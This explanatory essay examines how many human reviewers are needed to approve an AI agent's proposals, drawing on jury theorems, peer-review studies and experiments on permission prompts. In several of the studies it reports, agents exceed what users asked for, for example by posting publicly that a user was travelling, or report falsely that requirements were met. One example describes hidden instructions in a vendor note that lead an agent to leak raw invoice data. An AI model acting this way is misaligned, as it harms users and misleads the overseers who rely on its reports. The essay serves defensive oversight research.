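A panel of five already decides nearly all the easy proposals correctly, so adding ten more reviewers helps little there. On the hard proposals, where each reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right, the extra ten remove most of the remaining chance of a correct majority. Five is the best size in this example. A best size of this kind exists whenever reviewers' competence is further above one half on the easy proposals than it is below one half on the hard ones.

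The advantage over a larger panel is small, though. A panel of five gets the hard proposals right 16% of the time, and only by luck, because small samples are noisy. If the hard proposals are the dangerous ones, a panel reduced from 15 to five would still approve 84% of them. Making those proposals easier to judge would help far more than changing the panel's size.

Larger panels remain better if the mix of cases is more balanced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the jury theorem for reviewers whose competence varies from case to case. It requires each level of competence below one half to be no more common than the level equally far above it. The example above does not meet this condition because reviewers have a competence of 0.3 on a fifth of the proposals and 0.7 on none. When the condition holds, the chance of a correct majority rises with panel size, but it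 levels off below 100% if some cases mislead most reviewers. The limit is the share of cases in which competence is above one half, plus half the share in which it is exactly one half.

This version also answers a common objection to Condorcet's theorem, that no real crowd is infallible. According to the encyclopedia, the objection is correct and the problem lies in the theorem's premises. Votes can be independent once all their common causes are held fixed, including the evidence that everyone saw. But that evidence is sometimes misleading, and then each voter's chance of being right is below one half. So the two premises that together lead to certainty, independence and competence above one half, are almost never both true.

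### Discussion, effort and the question on the ballot

Discussion can make a panel more accurate even though it makes reviewers' votes more alike. It lets reviewers share information that only one of them had, and the encyclopedia conjectures that it usually raises competence. If 15 independent reviewers each have a competence of 0.6, their majority is right 78.7% of the time. If discussion raised their competence to 0.8 but made all 15 vote identically, the panel would be right 80% of the time. However, a persuasive member with bad information can make the panel less accurate.

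Competence can also depend on panel size. People on a large panel may put in less effort because they feel less responsible for the result. If enlarging a panel from 15 reviewers to 67 lowered competence from 0.65 to 0.55, the majority would be right 79% of the time instead of 89%. The jury theorems treat competence as fixed, so organisers who enlarge a panel should check whether people spend less time on each review.

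Some game theorists worry that reviewers might vote against their own judgement. A reviewer on a panel of nine affects the result only if the other eight split 4–4. One who suspects that a command is harmful might reason that, in such a split, four capable colleagues must think it is safe, and so vote for it. If everyone reasoned this way, the votes would no longer reflect anyone's judgement. According to the encyclopedia, this argument undermines itself because it assumes that the other eight vote sincerely. Many people also care about giving an honest answer, and on a large panel they have little reason not to, because each vote is very unlikely to decide the result.

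Critics also doubt that political or moral questions have correct answers. On this point, the theorems require only a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the vote, and the encyclopedia suggests that ambiguous questions are often the more serious problem in politics. If the ballot question is "Should we make this change?", some reviewers may answer whether it is safe and others whether they like it. Reviewers asked "Would this command delete customer data?" would all be judging the same factual question.

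### Choosing the most competent reviewers

If organisers know who the best reviewers are, they can choose them instead of drawing names at random. Suppose competence in the cooperative is spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. A random panel of any size is no better than a coin toss, because average competence is one half. The 15 most competent members each have a competence of almost 0.9, and if they vote independently, their majority is wrong only about three times in 100,000.

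When voting is free, Revel and colleagues recommend a panel that is a fixed fraction of the population. If competence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that fraction is between 17% and 50%, and they conjecture that it is close to a quarter. For the cooperative, a quarter would be about 2,500 people.

In the proof, the next two people on the list join the panel. As in the earlier calculation of panel sizes, they can change the result only if the existing panel is split by one vote. Adding them is worthwhile if the product of their odds of being right exceeds the chance that the correct side is one vote ahead divided by the chance that it is one vote behind. Revel and colleagues show that this ratio can't exceed the best reviewer's odds of being right.

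If the most competent person is right with probability 0.9, their odds of being right are nine to one. Adding two people whose odds are each better than three to one, which means a competence above 0.75, always improves the panel because the product of their odds is above nine. Everyone above 0.75 therefore belongs on the panel. When competence is spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, that is nearly a fifth of the population, whether it has 10,000 people or ten million.

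Magdon-Ismail and Xia reached a similar result for a system in which groups of people each send one representative. In their example, competence is spread from 0 to 0.99, and groups of five that each choose their most competent member produce representatives with an average competence of 0.825. Bigger groups produce better representatives, but each extra member helps less, while having more representatives makes a wrong majority exponentially less likely. If voting is free, the best group size is therefore constant, and in this example it is about six.

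Both results assume that any improvement is worth having, however small. A majority vote of the cooperative's 15 best reviewers is already wrong only three times in 100,000, so adding nearly 2,000 more could hardly help. When Magdon-Ismail and Xia included a cost that rises with the number of representatives, the best number grew no faster than the logarithm of the population, so going from 10,000 people to 100 million would at most roughly double it.

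Finding out who is competent is harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that judging competence by signs such as a university degree may be misleading. It also reports the philosopher David Estlund's argument that people could rightly object to being ruled by experts whose superiority nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt. Competence also varies by subject. Magdon-Ismail and Xia point out that choosing representatives for their skill on one issue can be disastrous on others, so the cooperative's best database engineers may not be the best judges of a change to its payment system. Experts with the same training may also share blind spots, and at a correlation of 0.3, a panel of 15 has an effective size of only about three.

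A panel of experts also gives up the sampling guarantee, because it no longer represents the other members. The cooperative could compromise by drawing the panel at random from members whose judgments of past proposals were borne out by the results. That would raise the panel's average competence, but its majority vote would be evidence only of what that group of members thinks.

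## Would a second panel decide the same way?

The most direct test of a 15-person panel is to draw another 15 people, give them the same proposals and count how often the two panels reach different decisions. Organisers can do this without knowing what the whole population thinks. Researchers have run similar tests on conference papers, grant applications and research ideas. Few of their panels decided by simple majority, but the results show how much a decision can depend on who happened to review it.

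### How often two panels should agree

Let f be the chance that a panel's majority differs from the population's. Two panels drawn separately agree when both match the population or both fail to, so

chance of agreement = (1 − f)² + f²

If the population splits 60–40, a panel of 15 has a chance f = 0.213 of deciding against the population's majority. Two such panels agree with probability 0.787² + 0.213² = 0.66, so they disagree about one time in three, although each matches the population almost four times in five.

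| Size of each panel | Two panels agree, 60–40 split | Two panels agree, 70–30 split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 58% |
| 3 | 54% | 66% |
| 15 | 66% | 90% |
| 67 | 91% | over 99% |

Individual reviewers will often disagree when opinion is closely divided, but that doesn't mean a large panel's decision would be arbitrary. In a population split 60–40, two randomly chosen reviewers agree only 52% of the time, barely more often than two coin tosses would match. A panel of 67 reviewers from the same population would still find the majority 95% of the time.

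Organisers can also use disagreements between two panels to estimate f, the chance that a panel's decision differs from the population's. Two independent panels of the same size disagree with probability 2f(1 − f), which lies between f and 2f because f is never more than one half. If they disagree on 20% of a batch of proposals, a panel of that size probably fails to match the population on between 10% and 20% of them.

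Agreement between two panels shows that a result is stable, but not that it is correct. When two panels disagree on a question of fact, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. But both can also be wrong together. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing that a command deletes customer data, two panels of 15 will both approve it about 90% of the time. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the example of two committees that would make consistent but incorrect decisions because both choose papers by their number of references.

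### Two committees for the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence chaired the 2014 programme of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 (26%) of the 166 papers that completed both reviews. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment, and the committees disagreed on 203 (23%) of 882 papers (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

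These committees didn't decide by majority vote. Usually at least three reviewers scored and discussed each paper, and then an area chair recommended a decision. The experiments therefore measure how stable that whole process is. If the "population majority" is the decision most such committees would reach, a 23% disagreement rate means that a committee decides against that majority on roughly 12% to 23% of papers.

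Each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers. If they had chosen papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35% of them. Careful review reduced that disagreement by only about a third. The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and these withdrawn papers count as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 27%.

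The committees disagreed more about accepted papers than about submissions overall. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The overall disagreement rate is lower because most submissions were rejected by both. One committee picked 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

Two panels that each reject few of an AI's proposals can agree on most decisions and still reject different proposals. At NeurIPS, two sets of committees reviewed the same group of papers, and reviewers could flag papers for an ethics review. One set flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22. They agreed about whether to flag roughly 96% of the papers, but only three papers had flags from both. Organisers who test a safety panel by having a second panel review the same proposals should therefore compare the two lists of rejected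 proposals as well as the overall agreement rate.

Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs who had handled the disputed papers what had happened. In 48% of the responses, the chairs called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. A second panel can therefore catch errors as well as show how much decisions vary by chance. For 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

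Seven years after the first experiment, Cortes and Lawrence checked whether the 2014 scores had predicted citations. They found no significant correlation among the 414 accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, and accepted papers cover a narrow range of scores, which makes any correlation harder to see. Still, a panel that exists to stop bad proposals mostly needs to recognize poor work, which these reviewers seem to have been able to do.

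### Discussion can push panels apart

Discussion can make a panel look more reliable than it is. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 reviewers with experience reviewing for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of US medical research. They divided the reviewers into four panels, which discussed and scored applications from the same pool. After discussion, members of the same panel agreed more with each other, but the panels agreed less with one another.

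Part of the reason was that reviewers talked about what the scores meant. The NIH scale labels scores with words such as "outstanding" and "exceptional" but doesn't define them closely, so each panel worked out its own interpretation. Pier and colleagues also describe a Finnish experiment in which 30 reviewers were randomly split into two panels that assessed the same 65 applications. Discussion didn't make their evaluations more reliable.

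The NIH-style panels averaged their members' scores, so the result may not carry over exactly to yes/no votes. But organisers shouldn't treat a panel's agreement after discussion as evidence that another panel would reach the same decision. If members also vote before the discussion, organisers can at least see how much the members already agreed.

### How many reviewers does a grant application need?

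Research on grant review has produced recommendations from five reviewers to almost 40,000, mainly because the researchers asked for different levels of precision. Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan (2008), in *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*, started from the standard formula for estimating an average:

n = (1.96 × σ / L)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of reviewers' scores, and L is the largest acceptable error at 95% confidence. At the time, NIH scored applications from 1 to 5. With σ = 1, four reviewers are enough to estimate the average to within one point, 384 to within 0.1 and 38,416 to within 0.01. As with the margin in a majority vote, estimating the average ten times as precisely takes a hundred times as many reviewers.

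Kaplan and colleagues had no suitable data on NIH reviewers, so they took σ from undergraduates' ratings of short film proposals. Five of those proposals had average scores between 3.46 and 3.64, and their ranking changed a great deal as more ratings came in. One proposal began near the bottom and settled in first place only after 25 reviewers.

NIH used differences as small as 0.01 in funding decisions, so the calculation is a fair criticism of that practice. But it's a poor guide to how many reviewers to recruit, because choosing the wrong application when two are that close does very little harm, as does getting a close vote wrong.

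Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, analyzed scores from 412 scientists. Each scored three of 48 NIH proposals, so each proposal had about 26 reviews. The scientists worked alone and didn't vote. The researchers estimated the *reliability* of an average score, meaning the share of its variation that comes from consistent differences between proposals. The overall score had a reliability of 0.2 with three reviewers and needed 12 to reach 0.5.

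Both figures follow from one formula. Let V be the variance due to consistent differences between proposals and E the variance due to everything else in one reviewer's score. Averaging n scores divides E by n, so

reliability = V / (V + E/n) = n / (n + E/V)

The two estimates imply that E is about 12 times V. Reliability is also the expected correlation between the average scores of two separate panels of the same size. If each panel funds its top-scoring half of the proposals, and the scores follow a normal curve, the panels agree on a fraction ½ + arcsin(reliability)/π of the proposals.

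| Reviewers per panel | Reliability | Two panels make the same decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 56% |
| 12 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 48 | 0.8 | 80% |
| 108 | 0.9 | 86% |

These numbers probably exaggerate the problem for a mixed batch of proposals. NIH eventually funded all 48 proposals in the study, half of them after revision, so reviewers had few very weak ones to agree about. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, show that estimates of agreement are likely to be zero when proposals vary little in quality. They found reliabilities above 0.6 across the full range of submissions to two funders.

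Reliability can also be high because reviewers use the same shortcuts. Reviewers in Forscher and colleagues' study agreed most about the quality of the investigator, perhaps because past grants and publications are easy to count. Reviewers who rely on such counts will give similar scores even if the counts are a poor measure of the proposal's quality.

In *Menage a Quoi*, Snell (2015) resampled repeated reviews from a postdoctoral fellowship competition and recommended five reviewers per application. With fewer than five, chance had a large effect on the results, and each reviewer beyond the fifth added little for the cost. Five is a sensible number on a limited budget, but a second panel of five could still make a different decision.

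### Judging research ideas

More recent studies have asked experts to judge research ideas before anyone has carried them out. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, turned 120 published management papers into short pitches without methods, results or names, and asked people to sort them into four levels of quality. An answer was correct if it matched the prestige level of the journal that had published the paper, a rough stand-in for the quality of the idea.

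The experts were 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and about three of them rated each pitch. Their agreement was close to zero on *Fleiss' kappa*, which measures how far several raters agree beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The experts' kappa was 0.047, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If they had used all four levels equally often, two experts would have given a pitch the same rating about 29% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They did better at placing pitches in roughly the right order, so they disagreed partly because they drew the lines between levels in different places. In a yes/no vote, reviewers have only one line to draw, but they can still disagree about where it belongs.

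The experts rated the pitches separately, and the researchers counted the most common rating as the panel's answer. This is closer to a simple majority vote than any other study here, although with four options the winning rating could have less than half the votes. The most common rating was right for 41.6% of pitches, compared with 36.2% for the average individual expert and 25% for guessing. The 41.6% excludes 31 pitches on which the vote tied, which a real panel would also have to decide.

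The researchers also recruited 174 junior researchers, who gave about 21 ratings per pitch, roughly seven times as many as the experts. The juniors' most common rating was right 40.8% of the time, almost as often as the experts' and slightly above the 39.7% for a filtered version of the expert panel. When the researchers drew smaller junior panels to match the size of the expert ones, accuracy fell to 36.1%. The extra reviewers made up for most of the difference in individual accuracy.

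A small AI model the researchers trained on past publication records got 59.2% right from the same pitches. The pitches therefore contained information about the answer that the human votes didn't reflect, so impossible questions don't fully explain the low human scores.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied AI-written proposals for AI safety research. Four of the ten participating researchers scored each group of three proposals. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in two separate pairs and revised their scores. Because the pairs didn't talk to each other, one pair could serve as a check on the other.

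Before discussion, researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which Baig and colleagues measured at 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that a researcher made with strong confidence after discussion.

The final test set has 92 pairs of proposals, and estimated human agreement with its labels is 77%. Each label comes from one confident researcher who scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, so no panel voted on it. The 77% applies to pairs that the researchers selected for being clear. An organisation that has to decide on every proposal must also judge unclear ones, and for those the 53% is a better guide.

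Even with 53% agreement, a larger panel could help somewhat. If every pair of proposals divided researchers equally closely, it would correspond to a split of about 62–38, and around 45 reviewers could identify the majority with 95% confidence. Ten researchers are too few to show whether a consistent majority of that size exists.

### Splitting one sample in two

Organisers can sometimes test a panel without drawing another one. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) used data from 267 volunteers who saw pairs of policy proposals from Brazil's 2022 presidential election and chose the one they preferred in each pair. The researchers calculated each proposal's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won.

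They then drew two separate random groups of 53 volunteers and compared the win rates of all 67 proposals. The R² was 0.72, a correlation of about 0.85. By the arcsine formula above, the two groups would put a proposal on the same side of the middle about 82% of the time. This is much better than the grant panels' agreement, but each win rate rested on about 50 comparisons, and the proposals ranged from popular health programmes to privatisation. The volunteers also weren't a random sample of Brazilians, so agreement between the groups is weak evidence of what Brazilians in general would prefer.

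The cooperative could do something similar with past proposals. If 30 randomly chosen members voted separately on each of 100 proposals, the organisers could divide the votes at random into two panels of 15 and count how often the majorities differed. A disagreement rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. If panels discuss proposals before voting, the organisers would need two real panels, because splitting one panel's votes would miss the differences between separate discussions.

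### Six jurors or twelve?

American courts have also disputed how large a panel must be. In *Williams v. Florida* (1970), the US Supreme Court allowed six-person juries and called the traditional number of 12 a historical accident. In *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), it ruled that a five-person jury, which had convicted a cinema manager over an obscene film, was so small that it violated his constitutional right to a jury trial.

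Justice Harry Blackmun's opinion relied heavily on statistics. If one person in ten holds a minority view, 28% of random 12-person juries will have nobody who holds it, compared with 53% of six-person juries. Blackmun also cited a model by Stuart Nagel and Marian Neef in which one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals. The best jury size in that model was between six and eight, but a different weighting could have given a different answer.

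The argument about minority views is a weak reason to draw the line between five and six. A jury of five has no member with the minority view in 59% of cases, only slightly more often than a jury of six. The difference between six and 12 is much larger. Much of the research that Blackmun cited also compared six with 12, yet the Court continued to allow juries of six. Justice Lewis Powell agreed that five was too few but criticised the opinion's reliance on "numerology".

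*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size* (Saks and Marti, 1997) combined 17 studies covering 2,061 real and mock juries. Twelve-person juries were more likely to include members of minority groups, deliberated longer and failed to reach a verdict more often. They may also have remembered testimony more accurately. Criminal juries usually need a unanimous verdict, so the higher rate of failed verdicts doesn't carry over to an odd-sized panel that decides by majority.

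It's harder to find out whether larger juries are more consistent. Smaller juries might convict some people whom most juries would acquit, and acquit about as many whom most would convict. The overall conviction rate would then stay the same, even though more verdicts would depend on which jury the defendant got. To detect this, researchers would need to show the same trial to several juries of each size and compare their verdicts.

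## What does limited attention do to the numbers?

Jurors hear a whole trial before they vote, but someone who approves an AI agent's actions may spend less than 20 seconds on each request. In some recent experiments, most of the people who worked this way approved bad requests. A majority vote then does worse than a single reviewer, because a panel rejects a bad proposal only if more than half of its members do.

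### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published the largest of these experiments in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment that showed them Claude Code's permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

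Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may be a selection effect, since testers who click through quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It caught 800 that a tester had approved and missed six that a tester had rejected. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment. That omission matters more for the automated check than for the testers, because a check that blocked everything would score 100%.

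Anthropic was using these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had a reason to make human approval look bad. The testers also had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. A developer would probably check a command more carefully if it could destroy a month of their own work.

Still, Anthropic's records of ordinary use suggest the same. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of them have a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users weren't randomly assigned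 to the two modes, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Most commands are safe, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people are inattentive. People may also reject a plan just because they want the work done differently. But the two figures are consistent with the experiment if users read the plans and approve the commands without reading them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Organisers can't tell from a record of 100 approvals whether the reviewer checked all 100 commands or none.

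### A majority of inattentive reviewers

If these testers voted independently, a majority of three would catch a dangerous command only 5.0% of the time, much less often than one tester alone. More reviewers would lower the figure further:

| Detection rate of one reviewer | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (early in a session) | 7.7% | 3.7% | 0.1% |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 5.0% | 2.0% | 0.03% |
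| 5% (after 50 prompts) | 0.7% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |

Condorcet's theorem predicts this decline when each reviewer misses more commands than they catch, but the decline would be slower if some commands were easier to catch than others. If everyone caught the same 13.6% of commands and missed the rest, a panel of any size would also catch 13.6%. Shared errors therefore keep a panel of poor reviewers from falling far below the individual rate. Even so, unless the organisers changed the voting rule, recruiting 15 people would give them the same result as recruiting one.

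### Better evidence or more reviewers?

Some bad requests are hard to recognise because the prompt leaves out the facts that make them bad. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A note from a vendor contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

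Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, six of them harmful, making 960 decisions in total. The researchers assigned 20 people to each of four interfaces. The plainest showed a short description of the action, and a second added its exact details. A third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of events in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The reviewer then had to decide whether that broke the user's instructions.

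| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Good requests refused | Median time | Harmful requests caught by a majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 38% |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 66% |
| Details, instructions and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 87% |
| Same facts, linked | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 96% |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that reviewers are independent and all the harmful requests are equally hard. A single reviewer detects 45% of harmful requests with the short description, so a panel of nine does worse than one person. The detection rate is 76% when reviewers have linked evidence, and the same panel then catches nearly all the harmful requests.

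Linked evidence took about twice as long to review as the short description. Nine reviews with linked evidence take about five minutes in total, enough time for 18 reviews of the short description. Using that time for a larger panel with the short description would be a mistake here, because a panel of 17 catches only 34% of harmful requests.

One reviewer with linked evidence refuses 14.2% of good requests, but a majority vote of nine independent reviewers refuses only about 0.4%, because five people rarely make the same mistake by chance.

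With 20 people per interface, all these estimates are rough. Even if every decision were independent, the 95% range for the detection rate with the short description would be about 36% to 54%. A panel of nine could therefore catch from 19% to 60% of harmful requests. With linked evidence, the panel's range would be 88% to 99%. The true ranges are wider because each person made several of the decisions. The evidence that linking helps more than showing the log alone is even weaker. After adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimate that linking reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

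The experiment also assumed that the software always describes the combined effect correctly. In a separate test, the researchers' monitoring software caught 107 of 120 violations. If a panel of nine caught 96% of the violations the software found and 38% of the others, it would catch about 89% overall. The panel might do worse, because a confident but incomplete summary could reassure reviewers who would otherwise have been suspicious.

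### Work that looks fine

A clearer display doesn't always help people find mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task, the agent had to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets for a family. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them ended up with the right answer.

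The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the steps behind them. People who correctly spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 seconds with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the old one, but the researchers don't consider that difference meaningful in such a small study. When people wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one.

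The contrast with the invoice experiment is probably partly due to where the evidence came from. Hossain and colleagues designed their system to record what the agent did without relying on the agent's own account. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based their annotations on that account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, reviewers saw a green tick. Everyone on a panel would see the same tick, which would have much the same effect as the opinion leader whose mistakes the other reviewers copy.

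A panel would also gain little by giving extra weight to confident votes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults were silent, meaning the code still passed the basic checks. Participants knew those checks didn't cover every requirement, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 missed cases that had confidence ratings.

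People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. They also tended to report checking more thoroughly than usual when they fixed the defect. Organisers could therefore judge which votes to trust by asking each person how carefully they checked and comparing the answer with that person's usual one.

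The average of 39% covers large differences between tasks. People fixed the defect in one task 75% of the time and in another only 8%. If fixing a defect is a fair proxy for voting against it, a majority of five would catch the easier defect about 90% of the time and the harder one about 0.5% of the time. Results also differed by skill. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six people in the first group and seven in the second.

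### How the process changes the vote

How often people approve a request can also depend on what they did before they saw it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling.

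One group approved or refused every action, and approved the seven unrequested ones 40.3% of the time. For another group, an AI model handled the routine actions and passed on the rest, including all seven unrequested ones, which the group approved 46.1% of the time. The last group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that came back to them.

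In the group that reviewed everything, most people refused six of the seven actions. The exception was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% approved. A panel of nine drawn at random from people like them would refuse the public post about 98% of the time, the reading of private messages about 82% of the time, and the call almost never. Nobody had asked for the call, but most people seem to be happy with it, so whether approving it is a failure depends on whether the panel should judge what was asked for or what people would accept.

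In the group that wrote rules, six of the seven requests won approval from a majority of the people who saw them. The wording was the same for both groups, but people who wrote rules didn't see requests in categories they had set to "never" or "allow". That can't explain all of the difference in approval between the groups. Even if the four people who never saw the request to buy a $25 airport lounge pass had all refused it, 54% of the group would have approved the purchase, compared with 32% of the people who reviewed every action.

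Yan didn't establish why this happened, and participants spent no real money on the simulated purchases. But if organisers change the review process, they may also change the population majority that a panel is meant to estimate. The participants wouldn't necessarily notice, since all three groups reported similarly high levels of control.

### When bad proposals are rare

Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were harmful, and more than a third in Yan's were unrequested. Most agents probably make far fewer bad requests, and people are worse at finding things they seldom see. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*, and Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with a visual search task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, and 30% when only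 1% did.

Even rarer targets can be much harder to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A majority of nine independent reviewers with a 27% detection rate would catch about 7% of such items.

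The rarity of a target mostly affects how much evidence people want before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "absent", but their ability to tell images with a target from images without one didn't reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists didn't reliably differ from novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so publication bias may have exaggerated the average.

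A standard model from signal detection theory illustrates how limited attention could affect a panel. It assumes that each reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious a proposal is and rejects the proposal if that impression passes a threshold. It also assumes that impressions of good and bad proposals follow normal curves of equal width. In the invoice experiment, reviewers with the linked evidence rejected 76% of bad requests and 14% of good ones, so the means of the two curves are about 1.77 standard deviations apart.

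If a shift in threshold alone explains the rise in misses from 7% to 30% that Wolfe and colleagues found, the shift was 0.95 standard deviations. The same shift would lower the reviewers' detection rate from 76% to 40% and their false-alarm rate from 14% to 2%. A majority of nine would then catch 27% of bad proposals instead of 96%, even though each reviewer could still tell good from bad as well as before. The shift might be smaller or larger for reading proposals than for searching pictures, but a shift of 0.70 would be enough to lower the detection rate to 50%.

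Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, put more weight on lapses of attention. They tested 60 people on searches in which 10% or 50% of trials had a target. A larger panel can average out such lapses, because reviewers' minds wander at different moments, as long as the detection rate stays above one half. If the misses come from a higher threshold instead, adding reviewers doesn't correct them, because the threshold affects all the reviewers in the same direction.

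### What helps people find rare problems?

Researchers have found the prevalence effect hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only attempt that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. This made people more alert during the long stretches in between, but it also raised the number of false alarms.

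Working in pairs may help in some settings. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites a laboratory mammogram task in which double reading reduced misses. In its own experiments, unequal rewards for different targets made people better at detecting the rare ones. Organisers could similarly give reviewers more credit for a correct rejection than for a correct approval.

Telling reviewers after every vote whether they were right can make them more inclined to approve. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards "absent" was larger in studies that gave feedback on every trial. When nearly everything is safe, the feedback mostly confirms that approving was correct. The bursts worked because people got feedback while bad cases were common.

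A visible mistake may also make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues found that the difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but 11 tasks are too few to determine how quickly alertness fades.

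### Why read carefully if your vote rarely matters?

Even a fresh reviewer may decide that careful reading isn't worth the effort, because one vote changes the result only when the others split evenly, and that happens less often on a larger panel. Economists call it *free-riding* when people benefit from work they leave to others. Mukhopadhaya's *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem* (2003) showed that free-riding can make a larger jury less accurate than a smaller one. Persico's *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (2004) examined how to choose a committee's size and voting rule when members must decide whether to inform themselves.

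Suppose a reviewer who reads carefully is right 70% of the time, and one who only skims might as well toss a coin. All of them want the right decision, but for each the effort of reading is worth as much as a three-point rise in the panel's chance of being right. If the others all read, the chance that they split evenly is

C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) × 0.21^((n − 1)/2)

and careful reading raises the panel's chance of being right by 0.2 times this. On a panel of five, the others split evenly 26% of the time, so reading adds 5.3 points and everyone does it. On a panel of nine they split evenly only 13.6% of the time. Reading then adds 2.7 points, which isn't quite enough.

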